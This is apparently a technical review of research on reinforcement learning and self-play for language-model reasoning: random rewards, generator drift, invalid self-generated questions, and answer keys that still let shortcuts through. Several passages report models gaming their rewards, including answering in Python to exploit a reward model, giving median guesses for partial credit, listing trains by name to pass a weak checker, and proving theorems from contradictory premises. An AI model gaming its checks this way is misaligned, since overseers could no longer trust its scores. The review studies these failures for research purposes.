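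Under the framework, a model cannot gain information about the task from a training signal that carries none beyond what the model already has. A reward decided by coin flips carries no information about the task at all, yet training on it can raise test scores considerably.

### Rewards that carry no information

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on an existing set of mathematics problems and varied what earned the reward. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points. Rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer raised it by 27.1 points, and rewarding agreement only where that majority answer was wrong raised it by 24.1 points. Rewards assigned at random, with a probability of one half, raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding any content in the answer box raised it by 13.8 points.

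According to the gradient condition, random rewards should have no effect on average, because every approach has the same chance of a reward and a − b is zero. But under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to 95.6%, and accuracy rose with it. Averaged over the different rewards, problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58% of the gain in accuracy. Much of the ability was evidently there before training, since the untrained model's score rose by 15 points when Shao and colleagues made it begin with "Let's solve this using Python".

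Code is only part of the explanation, though. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, rewarding the use of an answer box no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers still produced the full gain on MATH-500.

Researchers still dispute why a random reward should favour any habit. Shao and colleagues attribute it to GRPO's clip. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the clip limits increases in a token's probability to 20%. A token at 5% can rise only to 6%, but a token at 85% would have to reach 102% to hit the limit, so the clip never holds it back. Random rewards would then, on balance, push the model slightly toward whatever it already prefers. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, runs without the clip gave no reliable improvement.

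When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment, runs without the clip often improved, runs with it could get worse, and the clip affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Shao and colleagues nevertheless kept the clipping explanation in their February 2026 revision.

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. If n of G answers are correct, they calculate an expected loss of n(G − n)/G, which is 4 when 8 of 16 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. By their own definitions, this loss equals the total push that an accurate reward would have given the correct answers, so random rewards give those answers no push on average. The formula may explain why random rewards harm strong models less, but it doesn't explain why a model would improve.

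Some of the gain may come from memorization. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any problems this way. Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, where correct rewards gave steady gains and random ones gave no reliable improvement. But long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than novelty, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorization.

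Shao and colleagues report results for two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, so the type of problem stays the same. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which are too recent for the model to have seen, every reward other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This fits the memory explanation, although each year has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth more than three points.

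*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the model that appear to trigger recall of memorized answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so it largely assumes that such gains come from memory. Chen and colleagues argue that memory doesn't fully explain the gains, because a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs also improved under random rewards. They acknowledge that both the original Llama and the stronger model show signs of having been trained on MATH-500, which weakens the argument.

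Another part of the gain comes from fixing how the model responds to a prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the fixed text placed around a question, substantially lowers the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only recovers this loss. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that a single example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500 without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized evaluations and found discrepancies. They argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed what better prompting achieves without training.

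The effect varies with the model and the task. Shao and colleagues found that Llama and OLMo models mostly did not improve with random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse. *Mirage or Method?* (2025), which also used logic puzzles, found that such rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds.

These experiments show that a score on human-written problems can rise for reasons unrelated to what the reward was for. None of them shows a solver learning an artifact, because they did not use a generator's problems and a random reward has no regularity to learn. But a solver could learn to pick the longest option and, in the same run, stop making errors caused by its chat template. If the second change had the larger effect, its score on human-written problems would rise even though it had learned a shortcut.

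*Spurious Rewards* recommends training with a meaningless reward as a control. *Self-Questioning Language Models* includes a control of this kind, an answer-box reward that produced about two thirds of the gain on linear equations. Subtracting the control's gain from the real reward's gain gives a rough estimate of how much depended on the answer key, but that part could still be either skill or a shortcut.

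## What happens when the generator and the solver are trained together?

The invented examples so far assume a generator whose habits stay fixed while the solver learns. In self-play the generator learns too, and its reward depends on how the solver does on its problems. *R-Zero* gives the highest reward for questions the solver gets right half the time, and other systems also favour problems of medium difficulty.

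Such a rule rewards the generator based only on the solve rate. A realistic problem and a bizarre one earn the same reward if the solver gets each right half the time. The generator learned to write from human text, so its first problems may be fairly realistic, but nothing in the reward keeps them that way. Over training, they can drift away from the problems people meet in practice.

### How each adapts to the other

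*DARC* (2026) analyzes a stripped-down version of this arrangement. Each problem has a difficulty τ, the solver has an ability φ, and the solver succeeds with probability

v = 1/(1 + e^(−(φ − τ))).

The generator's reward is −|v − ½|, which is highest when the difficulty τ equals the solver's ability φ. As the solver improves, φ rises, so the generator has to keep raising τ to match. The slope of the reward with respect to τ is about +¼ just below φ and −¼ just above it, so updates of a fixed size will tend to overshoot φ instead of settling there. *DARC* uses this model to argue that joint training is inherently unstable.

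In this model, a problem can get harder in only one way. A real generator can make a problem harder by requiring a longer chain of reasoning, but also by adding arbitrary conditions or leaving something out. Suppose the solver has trained on ordinary problems until it gets 90% of them right, but gets only half of the strange ones right because it has seen so few. The strange ones now earn the generator more reward, so it writes more of them. The model cannot represent this shift because it treats two problems with the same τ as identical.

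The feedback can also work against a shortcut. If the solver always picks the longest option, its ten answers to a question are all the same, so the solve rate is either 0 or 1. With a correct answer key, *R-Zero*'s rule gives the generator no reward for either rate. The generator can earn a reward only from a question where the shortcut doesn't pick out one option, perhaps because all the options are equally long.

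A half-learned shortcut is harder to remove. Suppose the solver picks the longest option in half of its attempts and reasons in the other half, and its reasoning is right 20% of the time. Its solve rate is 0.6 on questions where the longest option is correct and 0.1 on the others. *R-Zero*'s formula, 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the solve rate, gives the generator a reward of 0.8 for the first kind of question and 0.2 for the second, so training strengthens the artifact. If the reasoning is right 80% of the time, the solve rates are 0.9 and 0.4 and the rewards are 0.2 and 0.8, so training weakens the artifact.

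By this calculation, joint training strengthens an artifact when the problems are too hard for the solver and weakens it when the solver can do almost as well without it. Real generators may not follow this pattern exactly, but one that keeps raising the difficulty would often produce problems that are too hard for the solver and so strengthen the artifact.

### Planting and repairing bugs

The most careful study of drift is *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), which trained a single model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, both to plant bugs in working programs and to fix them. The study used 900 training tasks, each with a description, a correct program and unit tests.

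For each task, the generator rewrites the correct program four times. A rewrite is a valid bug if it runs but fails at least one test. The solver then sees the task, the buggy program and part of the test output, and makes four attempts at a repair. The two roles have these reward rules:

- The solver earns a reward for each repaired program that passes the tests.
- The generator gets −1 for an invalid bug. For a valid one, its reward depends on the share of repairs that succeed. It favours shares between 0.25 and 0.75 and includes a penalty of 0.2 for the extremes.

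With four attempts, the share can only be 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, so training in effect favors bugs that the solver fixes sometimes but not always. The tests can confirm that a program is broken, but not that anyone would have broken it that way.

To test whether practice on such bugs helps with other bugs, Choi and colleagues built a benchmark called BugSourceBench. Its main version has 127 test tasks, each with four buggy programs from different sources. The first is the correct program with one to four small edits by human annotators. The second is a failed solution by the language model GPT-5 mini, which annotators edited while keeping it wrong. The other two are unedited failures by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and by a stronger model, GPT-OSS-20B. Because all four sources share the same tasks and tests, any difference in fix rate between them must come from the bugs.

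Bugs from different sources differ. Choi and colleagues represented each change from a correct program to a buggy one as a vector, and found that its nearest neighbours among the bugs for other tasks tended to come from the same source. Human-edited programs had more logic errors, GPT-OSS-20B missed more edge cases, and Qwen made more mistakes with types and library functions. Some of the clustering probably reflects how the bugs were made. A human bug is a few edits to the reference program, while a model's failed attempt is an entirely different program, so the two changes would look different even if the underlying mistake were the same.

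The fix rates, with one repair attempt per bug, were as follows:

| Source of the bugs | Base model | Solver only, generator frozen | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.3% | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Human-edited | 30.8% | 30.7% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 7.1% | 10.2% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 25.8% | 27.9% | 29.1% | 36.1% |

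### Did self-play make the solver worse?

In the table, self-play beats the base model on all four bug sources, with a gain of 5.4 points on human bugs. It falls below the run with a frozen generator only on Qwen's own errors, by 1.5 points. The table therefore doesn't support Choi and colleagues' statement that self-play improved the repair of self-generated bugs but degraded the repair of real-world ones.

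In the training curves, fix rates under self-play rise early and later fall from their peak, especially on human and human-edited bugs. The checkpoint in the table evidently had not lost its gains, so it was still better than the model at the start of training.

(The paper's main text also describes performance on human bugs as unchanged by training the solver alone, at 30.8% before and 30.7% after. These must be the rates for human-edited bugs. A table in the appendix gives 58.3% for human bugs, and only that figure is consistent with an average of 25.8%.)

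One comparison in the appendix, which tests whether drift depends on the generator and solver sharing weights, suggests a much larger decline. In it, ordinary self-play with shared weights fixed only 31.7% of human bugs and 20.9% of bugs overall. If those rates come from the end of training, self-play had by then lowered the model's score on human bugs by more than 26 points compared with the base model. But something else could explain the difference from the 63.7% in the main results, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Separate weights did not help, with an average of 19.6%.

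Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct. Self-play lowered its fix rate on human bugs from 51.6% to 50.8%, a difference of one task in 127.

The label "human" also needs care. The annotators deliberately planted these bugs in correct programs, as the generator does, so they are not a sample of the mistakes programmers make. The accidental bugs are in the two sets of unedited model failures. Whether a solver learns more from accidental bugs than from planted ones is a separate question.

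### Anchoring the generator to real examples

Anchored Self-Play adds a small reference set of bugs from the same four sources, taken from tasks outside the test set. The generator earns an extra reward when its bug resembles the five nearest reference bugs, with similarity again measured by comparing vectors of the change to the program. The solver practises on some of the reference bugs as well as on generated ones.

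Mixing in reference bugs alone raised the average fix rate from 29.1% to 29.5%, and the similarity reward alone raised it to 30.9%. Using both raised it to 36.1%. With 508 test programs, the sampling error on each average is nearly two points, so only the combination is clearly better than ordinary self-play.

It's not obvious why the similarity reward and the mixing should depend on each other. Choi and colleagues suggest that the reward makes the generated bugs more realistic, while the mixing keeps exposing the solver to realistic bugs as the generator changes. Exposure to the reference bugs can't be enough by itself, because the run with a frozen generator had access to the same bugs and averaged 27.9%. Greater similarity doesn't seem to account for the whole gain either. When Choi and colleagues grouped test tasks by how closely the generated bugs resembled real ones, the anchored solver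 did better than the ordinary one within each group.

Most of the improvement over self-play is on the two models' errors, at 12.6 and 8.7 points. The improvement on human bugs is 1.3 points, about two tasks out of 127. The conference abstract gives 3.4 points for human-authored bugs, which matches the average over the human and human-edited sets. For the checkpoints in the table, then, the benefit is smallest on human bugs, where self-play had supposedly done harm. For DeepSeek-Coder, the gain on human bugs was larger, from 50.8% to 58.3%.

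Choi and colleagues then varied which sources the reference set contained:

| Reference set | Human | Human-edited | Qwen-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (self-play) | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 29.1% |
| Human bugs only | 67.5% | 37.8% | 11.8% | 11.0% | 32.0% |
| Model bugs only | 65.4% | 41.7% | 13.4% | 17.3% | 34.4% |
| All four sources | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 36.1% |

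(The paper gives the averages for the two middle rows the other way round, but the rates for the four sources add up as shown here.)

The reference set influences what the solver gets better at. Human references gave the best result on human bugs but scored lower than self-play on GPT-OSS-20B's bugs. However, the solver didn't always improve most on the kind of bug in its reference set. Using only model bugs as references helped slightly more with human bugs than the full mixture did, and far less with model bugs. Some of these differences are only a few tasks.

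Another run fits the idea that the generator's range matters. When Choi and colleagues restricted the generator to a fixed set of small mutations, the solver averaged 23.4%, below the base model's average. It did slightly better than the base model on human-written bugs, which are also small edits, and worse on everything else.

Narrow skill would produce that pattern, and it is also consistent with the rest of the study. A solver that practises on increasingly odd bugs may get better at repairing them and forget some of what it knew about ordinary ones, without learning any false rule. The solver in the study may instead have learned to spot some mark of a planted bug, as a solver could with the comments in DebugBench. Choi and colleagues show that the fix rates fall and infer that the solver has overfitted to its generator, but their experiments do not isolate a shortcut.

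*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) also keeps the generator close to real problems by having it write simpler versions of given problems the solver has failed to solve.

### Why R-Zero's gains fade

In mathematics, *R-Zero* also improves early and then declines. Li and colleagues report in *R-Diverse* that *R-Zero*'s average score on seven mathematics benchmarks with the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. With the eight-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 49.2 to 54.7, then fell only to 53.1.

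*R-Diverse* attributes the decline to a lack of variety that *R-Zero*'s penalty for repetition fails to detect. The penalty groups the questions in a batch by shared wording, using a measure called BLEU, and subtracts a question's group size divided by the batch size from its reward. This leaves the generator two ways to repeat itself cheaply:

- It can reuse questions from earlier rounds, since the penalty covers only the current batch. *R-Diverse* calls this the local diversity illusion.
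- It can reword a question that needs the same solution. This is the surface diversity illusion, of which the puzzles about chickens and rabbits and about cars and wheels are an example.

To measure the first, *R-Diverse* looked up each new question's three nearest neighbours from earlier rounds and asked GPT-4o whether it duplicated any of them. The share of duplicates in *R-Zero* rose from 71% to 84%. Both figures are probably too high, because GPT-4o was told to count two problems as duplicates if they use the same core method, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. The store of earlier questions also grows with each round, so a new question is more likely to have a close neighbour even if the generator hasn't changed. But the share fell from 59% to 53% under *R-Diverse*'s method, where the store grew in the same way, so growth alone doesn't explain the rise in *R-Zero*.

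That method changes the penalty in two ways. First, it remembers. Let M be the set of vectors for all earlier questions that passed the filter, and let m and a be the highest and the average cosine similarity between a new question and the members of M. The memory penalty is

½ max(0, m − 0.5) + ½ max(0, a − 0.25).

A question with m = 0.9 and a = 0.35 has a penalty of 0.25, which cancels half of the maximum difficulty reward of 0.5 in this version. The first term discourages copies of a single old question, and the second discourages new questions in an area the generator has already covered heavily. The solver also gets 30% of its practice from stored questions, so that it doesn't forget them as the generator's questions change.

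Second, *R-Diverse* compares solutions instead of wording. A code model translates each question into a short Python function with the numbers as arguments and neutral variable names, so that "chickens" and "cars" both become x. Another model converts the function into a vector. Two puzzles with the same solution should then have nearly the same vector, even if their stories differ.

With both changes, the smaller model's score kept rising for five rounds and reached 52.6. It reached 49.6 without the memory penalty and 50.5 without the comparison of solutions. The questions stayed close to the difficulty that the reward targeted. In each round, the solver that the generator had trained against had a solve rate of between 47% and 50.5%, measured against GPT-4o's answers.

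### Questions without an answer

A later study casts doubt on how much of the decline comes from repetition. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran both methods on the same four-billion-parameter model and reported the best of five rounds for each:

| Mathematics average | In *R-Diverse* | In *Questioning the Questions* |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| *R-Zero*, best round | 49.1 | 49.1 |
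| *R-Diverse*, best round | 52.6 | 49.8 |

The advantage of *R-Diverse* over *R-Zero* shrinks from 3.5 points to 0.7. The two studies' scores for the untrained model also differ by 3.6 points, which is more than any single component of *R-Diverse* contributed in its own tests. The decline did replicate, and after ten rounds *R-Zero* was 11.6 points below the base model.

*Questioning the Questions* reports that three types of question made up 59.5% of a 200-question sample from *R-Zero*'s fifth round, according to the model that grouped them. BLEU had split the largest type into 22 groups, each with its own small penalty.

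But the same study also finds that many of the questions have no valid answer. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 76.5% of the questions valid in the first round and only 39.5% in the fifth. Of the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, only 27.6% were valid, so invalid questions were about 1.7 times as likely to pass as valid ones.

This probably results directly from rewarding middling difficulty. *R-Zero* measures difficulty by how much the solver's answers agree. When a question contradicts itself or lacks a necessary condition, the solver's answers disagree, much as they do when a question is hard. The generator can therefore earn the same reward for a flawed question as for a sound one of middling difficulty.

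*R-Diverse* contains an example, although the paper presents it as a sign of growing sophistication. A fifth-round question calls a number n "super-divisible" if φ(n) mod d is prime for every divisor d of n, where φ(n) counts the integers up to n that share no factor with it. The question asks for the smallest such number with a further property. No number is super-divisible, because 1 divides every n and any integer mod 1 is 0, which is not prime. The comparison of solutions would not have caught this either, because its prompt tells the code model to write a program for the most likely intended meaning of a flawed question instead of pointing out the flaw.

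To test whether invalid questions do harm, the experimenters trained the base model on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original set, and GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them in the second. The model averaged 49.9 in mathematics after training on the repaired set and 46.5 after training on the original, which was hardly better than no training. Because GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model, its repairs may have improved the questions in other ways too. Still, this experiment is better evidence of a cause than the correlation between repetition and decline.

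Neither explanation requires the solver to use a shortcut. A solver that repeatedly practises three types of question acquires a narrow skill, and one rewarded for agreeing with a meaningless majority answer learns from unreliable labels.

### Screening what the generator writes

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied joint training in a setting where validity is easy to check. It used the deduction task from *Absolute Zero*, in which the solver predicts a program's output, and nearly the same generator reward. The experiments varied whether the solver's reward came from the true output or from agreement among its own sixteen answers, and whether a screen kept out programs that crash or give different outputs on two runs.

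With the screen, the solver's accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when it was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward. A solver rewarded for agreement soon gave the same wrong answer every time, which earns the full reward. A solver rewarded for the true output failed because the generator filled the training set with programs whose output depended on chance or display details, so no solver could have predicted it.

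The second failure disappeared when Pu and colleagues replaced Python with a tiny language in which every program has exactly one output. Solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting accuracy without a screen, but solvers rewarded for agreement still collapsed.

Small leaks did damage before test scores showed it. When the screen let through 5% of the bad programs, the training gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. A validation score that combined several tests stayed near its baseline until the leak was much larger, although accuracy on output prediction had already collapsed at 40%.

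This kind of screen checks that a problem has a definite answer, but not that it is realistic. Choi and colleagues used a comparable screen throughout, requiring every bug to run and fail a test, but their solver got worse on human bugs late in training. Screening may therefore prevent collapse but not drift.

### When the problems are open-ended requests

Training can drift further when no program can check the answers. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote requests like those people send to a chatbot and then responded to them. A reward model, which is a language model trained to predict human preferences, scored the responses. The solver was trained to raise the score and the generator to lower it, so the generator did best when it wrote requests the solver handled badly, and it got no bonus for requests of medium difficulty.

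The requests got harder, but also stranger. After 500 training steps, one was a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, one was for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank. After 1,500, one was for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters.

In some runs, the exchange eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". They had already penalized moving too far from the original model, partly to keep the generator from producing meaningless text. With one reward model, the solver began answering most requests in Python, even when code wasn't useful. The solver was exploiting a weakness in the reward model rather than a regularity in the requests, so this behavior would also earn reward on human-written requests if the same reward model scored them.

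To address this, Kuba and colleagues added a quality score from the original model to both roles' rewards. The score gives one point for each of seven criteria, such as whether the task is identifiable and whether the response answers the core of it. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

The quality score's effect on the final model depended on where training started. GPT-4o judged how often each model's responses beat those of the original Llama on a set of standard requests. When self-play started from the original model, the final model won 40.6% of the time with the quality score and 40.1% without it, which is practically no difference. When self-play started from a model that had already trained on human-written requests and won 40.9% of the time, it raised the rate to 43.1% with the quality score and lowered it to 40.0% without it.

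Even with the quality score, results got worse on Koala, a subset of requests typical of chatbot users. Kuba and colleagues think this is probably because their generator writes in a structured style, which real users often don't. This is one of the few cases in which researchers attribute worse results to a generator's style, but they did not test the explanation, for example by rewriting the Koala requests in that style. One of the quality score's seven points is for an instruction that is "clear, specific, and well-structured", so the score may have contributed to the problem by rewarding the generator for writing that way.

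## Does a correct answer key prevent shortcuts?

A correct answer key does not rule out shortcuts. In the longest-option example, every rewarded answer was correct, yet training still favoured a rule that ignored the question. A key produced by running code or checking a proof might still seem much safer than one based on a model's opinion. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues describe the Python interpreter as a grounded source of reward and expect it to help prevent the hacking that occurs with learned reward models.

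A correct answer key prevents some shortcuts. An interpreter compares outputs, so a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward. But the interpreter determines only what a program does, not which program should represent the task. In self-play, the generator usually makes that choice.

### What an exact checker leaves unchecked

Proof checkers have the same limitation. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a program called the kernel accepts a proof only if its conclusion follows from its premises. But a person or a model first has to translate the problem into Lean, and the kernel does not check whether the translation matches the original problem.

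*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives an example from an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The original problem concerns an infinite repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is N. One assumption in the Lean version was that the sequence does not have period zero. But every sequence has period zero, because shifting it by zero places changes nothing. The assumptions were therefore contradictory. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model proved the theorem without doing any combinatorics, and Lean's kernel correctly accepted the proof.

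In self-play, such a theorem could train the solver to look for contradictions. If the solver found the contradiction in half of its attempts, the theorem would fall in the middle of the pass band, and every reward would reinforce this habit. A theorem that is simply false would do less harm, because no attempt could prove it and the loop would discard it.

Extra checks catch some of these errors. *Algebraic World Model* (2026), which uses Lean to verify claims about games, reports that a separate audit flagged all six theorems that were true only because their premises were impossible or they covered no starting positions. Neither the audit nor Lean's kernel detected errors that the experimenters had introduced into the game's rules. A model's own review may not help much. *AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean library for statistical learning theory, describes three wrong statements that an AI agent missed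 in several rounds of review before a person found counterexamples.

Lenient scoring can also reward shortcuts, even when the key is correct. In *PhysEvolve*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a simple form of self-play in which a physics simulator supplied the true values and near misses earned partial credit. On questions about physical parameters, the solver's average reward was 0.787, although only 5.4% of its answers were exactly right. It often gave the median of the possible values, which is never very far off. On other questions, it often gave a starting velocity of zero.

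The partial credit also distorted the generator's reward, which was highest when the solver's average score was one half. If every answer to a question was wrong but earned half credit, the generator still received the highest reward.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes a similar weakness in logic puzzles about trains. The solver has to find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The basic checker tests the rule only on the trains in the puzzle, so a list of the eastbound trains by name passes too. A stricter checker renames the trains first, so the list fails but a real rule still passes.

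The experimenters trained two copies of a model that differed only in which checker was used to compute the reward. When it was the basic checker, a gap between the model's scores on the two checkers appeared partway through training and kept growing. When it was the stricter one, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, but it is good evidence that the checker caused the listing.

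A better checker can fix problems like these, but it can't do much about a regularity in the problems themselves.

### Three gates

*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, by Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, examines both kinds of problem in one loop. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, until it usually read "at most n" as "below n". When asked how many prices in a list are at most 10, this planted model tends to leave out any price of exactly 10. They then tested whether self-play could remove the misreading.

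Each round of the loop has five steps:

1. The generator receives 3,000 requests for tasks on assigned topics. For each task about following a specification, it writes a one-sentence specification, a program that implements it, and one call to that program.
2. One of several methods supplies the answer key.
3. The solver, which is the same model, sees the specification and the call but not the program. It makes eight attempts to predict the output.
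4. The loop keeps the tasks on which between one and seven attempts match the key.
5. The model trains on up to two matching solutions per task, and the trained model starts the next round.

This method, expert iteration, differs from GRPO in that the model only imitates its successes and gets no negative weight for its failures.

Let y be the true output of a task, b the output under the misreading, κ the key, and h the number of attempts that match the key. A task can directly correct the misreading only if it passes three gates:

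- **Generation:** the generator writes a task on which b ≠ y.
- **Key:** κ = y, so the key contradicts the misreading.
- **Pass band:** 1 ≤ h ≤ 7, so the solver sometimes gives the right answer but not always.

If the key equals b instead, the loop rewards the misreading.

### Two keys from the same interpreter

Chauhan and colleagues compared two answer keys for these tasks. The first came from running the generator's own program. For the second, they had the version of the model from before they planted the misreading write its own program from the same specification, then ran that program on the generator's call. A control run had no "at most" tasks. They planted the misreading at two strengths and ran each twice.

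The table gives the share of answers that were true after three rounds, on test items where the limit is in the list and the two readings therefore differ:

| Planting | Before self-play | Generator's own program | Unplanted model's program | No "at most" tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, first run | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Strong, second run | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Weak, first run | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
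| Weak, second run | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The generator's own program failed at the second gate. In three rounds that Chauhan and colleagues audited, it gave the "below n" answer on all 1,302 tasks they could check. They acknowledge that this result was almost guaranteed, because they had fine-tuned the generator to write such programs.

Models' natural errors also carry over into the tests meant to catch them. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) made the earlier comparison between tests written after the code and tests written independently, in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models attempt tasks from three programming benchmarks, kept only programs whose faults were not too obvious, and then had the models write tests. Asking the models to reason step by step did not stop errors from carrying over. Even the independent tests missed three quarters of the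 faults, so independence helps but does not make an answer key reliable.

In the false-belief study, the second key moved the solver toward the truth in all four runs. Chauhan and colleagues continued one of the strong runs to six rounds, and its truth rate reached 0.88. They regard this result as an upper limit on what a second program can achieve, because they already knew that the model writing the key did not have the planted error. In practice, nobody knows in advance which errors that model must not have, and different models often share errors.

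### When the solver is always wrong

The third gate blocked the correction of a second planted misreading, in which the model counts from zero when it looks for "the k-th smallest" value, so it gives the third smallest when asked for the second. Once this misreading was planted, the model counted from zero at least 99% of the time.

In the first round of a strongly planted run, the unplanted model's program gave the right key on 395 of 428 such tasks, but only one task reached training. A solver that gives the right answer once in a hundred attempts has about an 8% chance of giving it at least once in eight attempts, so the loop discards about 92% of the tasks that could correct it. After six rounds, the misreading had fallen only from 100% to 96%.

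The block is not absolute. In another run it fell to 61%, and it first changed after training on only eight such tasks. Chauhan and colleagues do not know why. For the "at most" misreading, progress tended to lead to more progress, because more corrective tasks get through the pass band when the solver is sometimes right. In the run that went furthest, the number of these tasks rose from 9 in the first round to 114 in the fourth.

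GRPO has the same weakness, so under either method a correct answer key helps least with the errors a solver makes most consistently.

### A new rule that fits the same data

The "at most" correction had a side effect. Take the prices 4, 7, 10 and 13, and suppose the solver has to count those that are at most some limit:

| Rule | Limit 10 | Limit 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: count values up to and including the limit | 3 | 2 |
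| Old misreading: count values below the limit | 2 | 2 |
| Replacement: count values below the limit, plus the nearest value at or above it | 3 | 3 |

The replacement rule gives the right answer when the limit is 10, which is in the list, but wrongly counts the 10 when the limit is 9, which is not in the list. The old misreading gave the right answer for a limit of 9.

The generator almost never wrote a question of the second kind. In the runs with the unplanted model's key, the limit was absent from the list in only 4 of its 10,924 "at most" tasks, so the replacement rule earned practically the same reward as the correct one. The replacement rule is a shortcut that works only because of an artifact, the limit's near-constant presence in the list.

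Chauhan and colleagues also tested the model on 50 neighbour items, which are close to the trained cases but can have different answers under a shortcut and the true rule. Here, these were lists without the limit. In the six-round run, the share of answers to these items that were too high rose from 0.07 to 0.46. When the model gave only its most likely answer, it got 37 of the 50 right before the correction and 23 afterwards. A test made up only of lists that contain the limit would have shown only the rise in the truth rate from 0.03 to 0.88.

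The other three runs also overcounted more after three rounds, with shares between 0.18 and 0.24. The share never exceeded 0.07 in the runs with the generator's own key or in the controls.

The pattern of errors fits the replacement rule fairly well. The solver overcounted most often when the next value in the list was exactly one above the limit. It never overcounted when the list had no value above the limit, so it had not learned to add one to every count. In the strongly planted runs, most wrong counts equalled the right count plus the number of copies of the next value. In the weakly planted runs, only about a third to a half did, so the rule does not fully describe what those solvers did.

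### Why the solver might have learned it

Chauhan and colleagues offer three explanations, and their data cannot separate them.

First, the corrective tasks were one-sided. Every correction amounted to "count the element equal to the limit too", and nothing showed the solver what to do when no element equaled the limit.

A second possibility is that the loop trained the solver on bad reasoning. The loop selects solutions by their final answers, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out can enter the training set. One solution listed the values below 9 as 7, 1, 13 and 7, wrongly including 13 but still reaching the correct count of 4. Of the 840 training solutions that the experimenters could analyze, 11% listed a value above the limit and still matched the answer key. In the first round of each run, about a fifth to a quarter of the few solutions they could check did the same, so the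 rule may have spread from there.

The third explanation is that the planting itself caused the problem. The fine-tuning examples also always had the limit in the list. The model may have learned to count only the values before the first one that reaches the limit. Once self-play taught it to include that value too, it would overcount whenever the value was larger than the limit.

Only the first two explanations would apply to an ordinary generator. A direct test would be to add tasks without the limit and check whether the overcounting disappears, but nobody has done this successfully.

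Chauhan and colleagues also studied errors that the model already made, which don't have the third problem. In Python, the remainder from the % operator takes the sign of the divisor, so −7 % 3 is 2, but the model often gives −1. Adding the divisor corrects this, since −1 + 3 = 2. However, 9 divides −90 exactly, so −90 % 9 is 0, and a solver that always adds the divisor answers 9.

An answer key produced by running the program cut the original error from about 41% of answers to 10% in one run and 6% in another. But the trained solvers answered with the divisor on 29% to 38% of exact divisions, compared with 10% for the untrained model. One control run, which never trained on a task that exposed the original error, also answered with the divisor 19% of the time, so corrective tasks cannot be the only cause.

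The result for rounding was even weaker. Python rounds ties to the nearest even number, so 54.5 becomes 54. The untrained model usually answers 55. Training on the interpreter's answer key nearly eliminated this error in both runs, but only one of the two solvers then began rounding other ties toward zero.

These results come from one four-billion-parameter model, with only two runs per condition and no more than a few hundred training examples per round in the "at most" runs. The loop also used expert iteration instead of reinforcement learning. The study comes close to showing that a solver can learn a shortcut from a correct answer key, but it does not show how often this would happen with an ordinary generator.

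### Asking for the missing cases

In two further runs, Chauhan and colleagues told the generator to write the missing tasks, giving half of the "at most" requests to topics in which the limit does not appear in the list. The limit still appeared in the list in all 2,061 of the resulting tasks that they could check.

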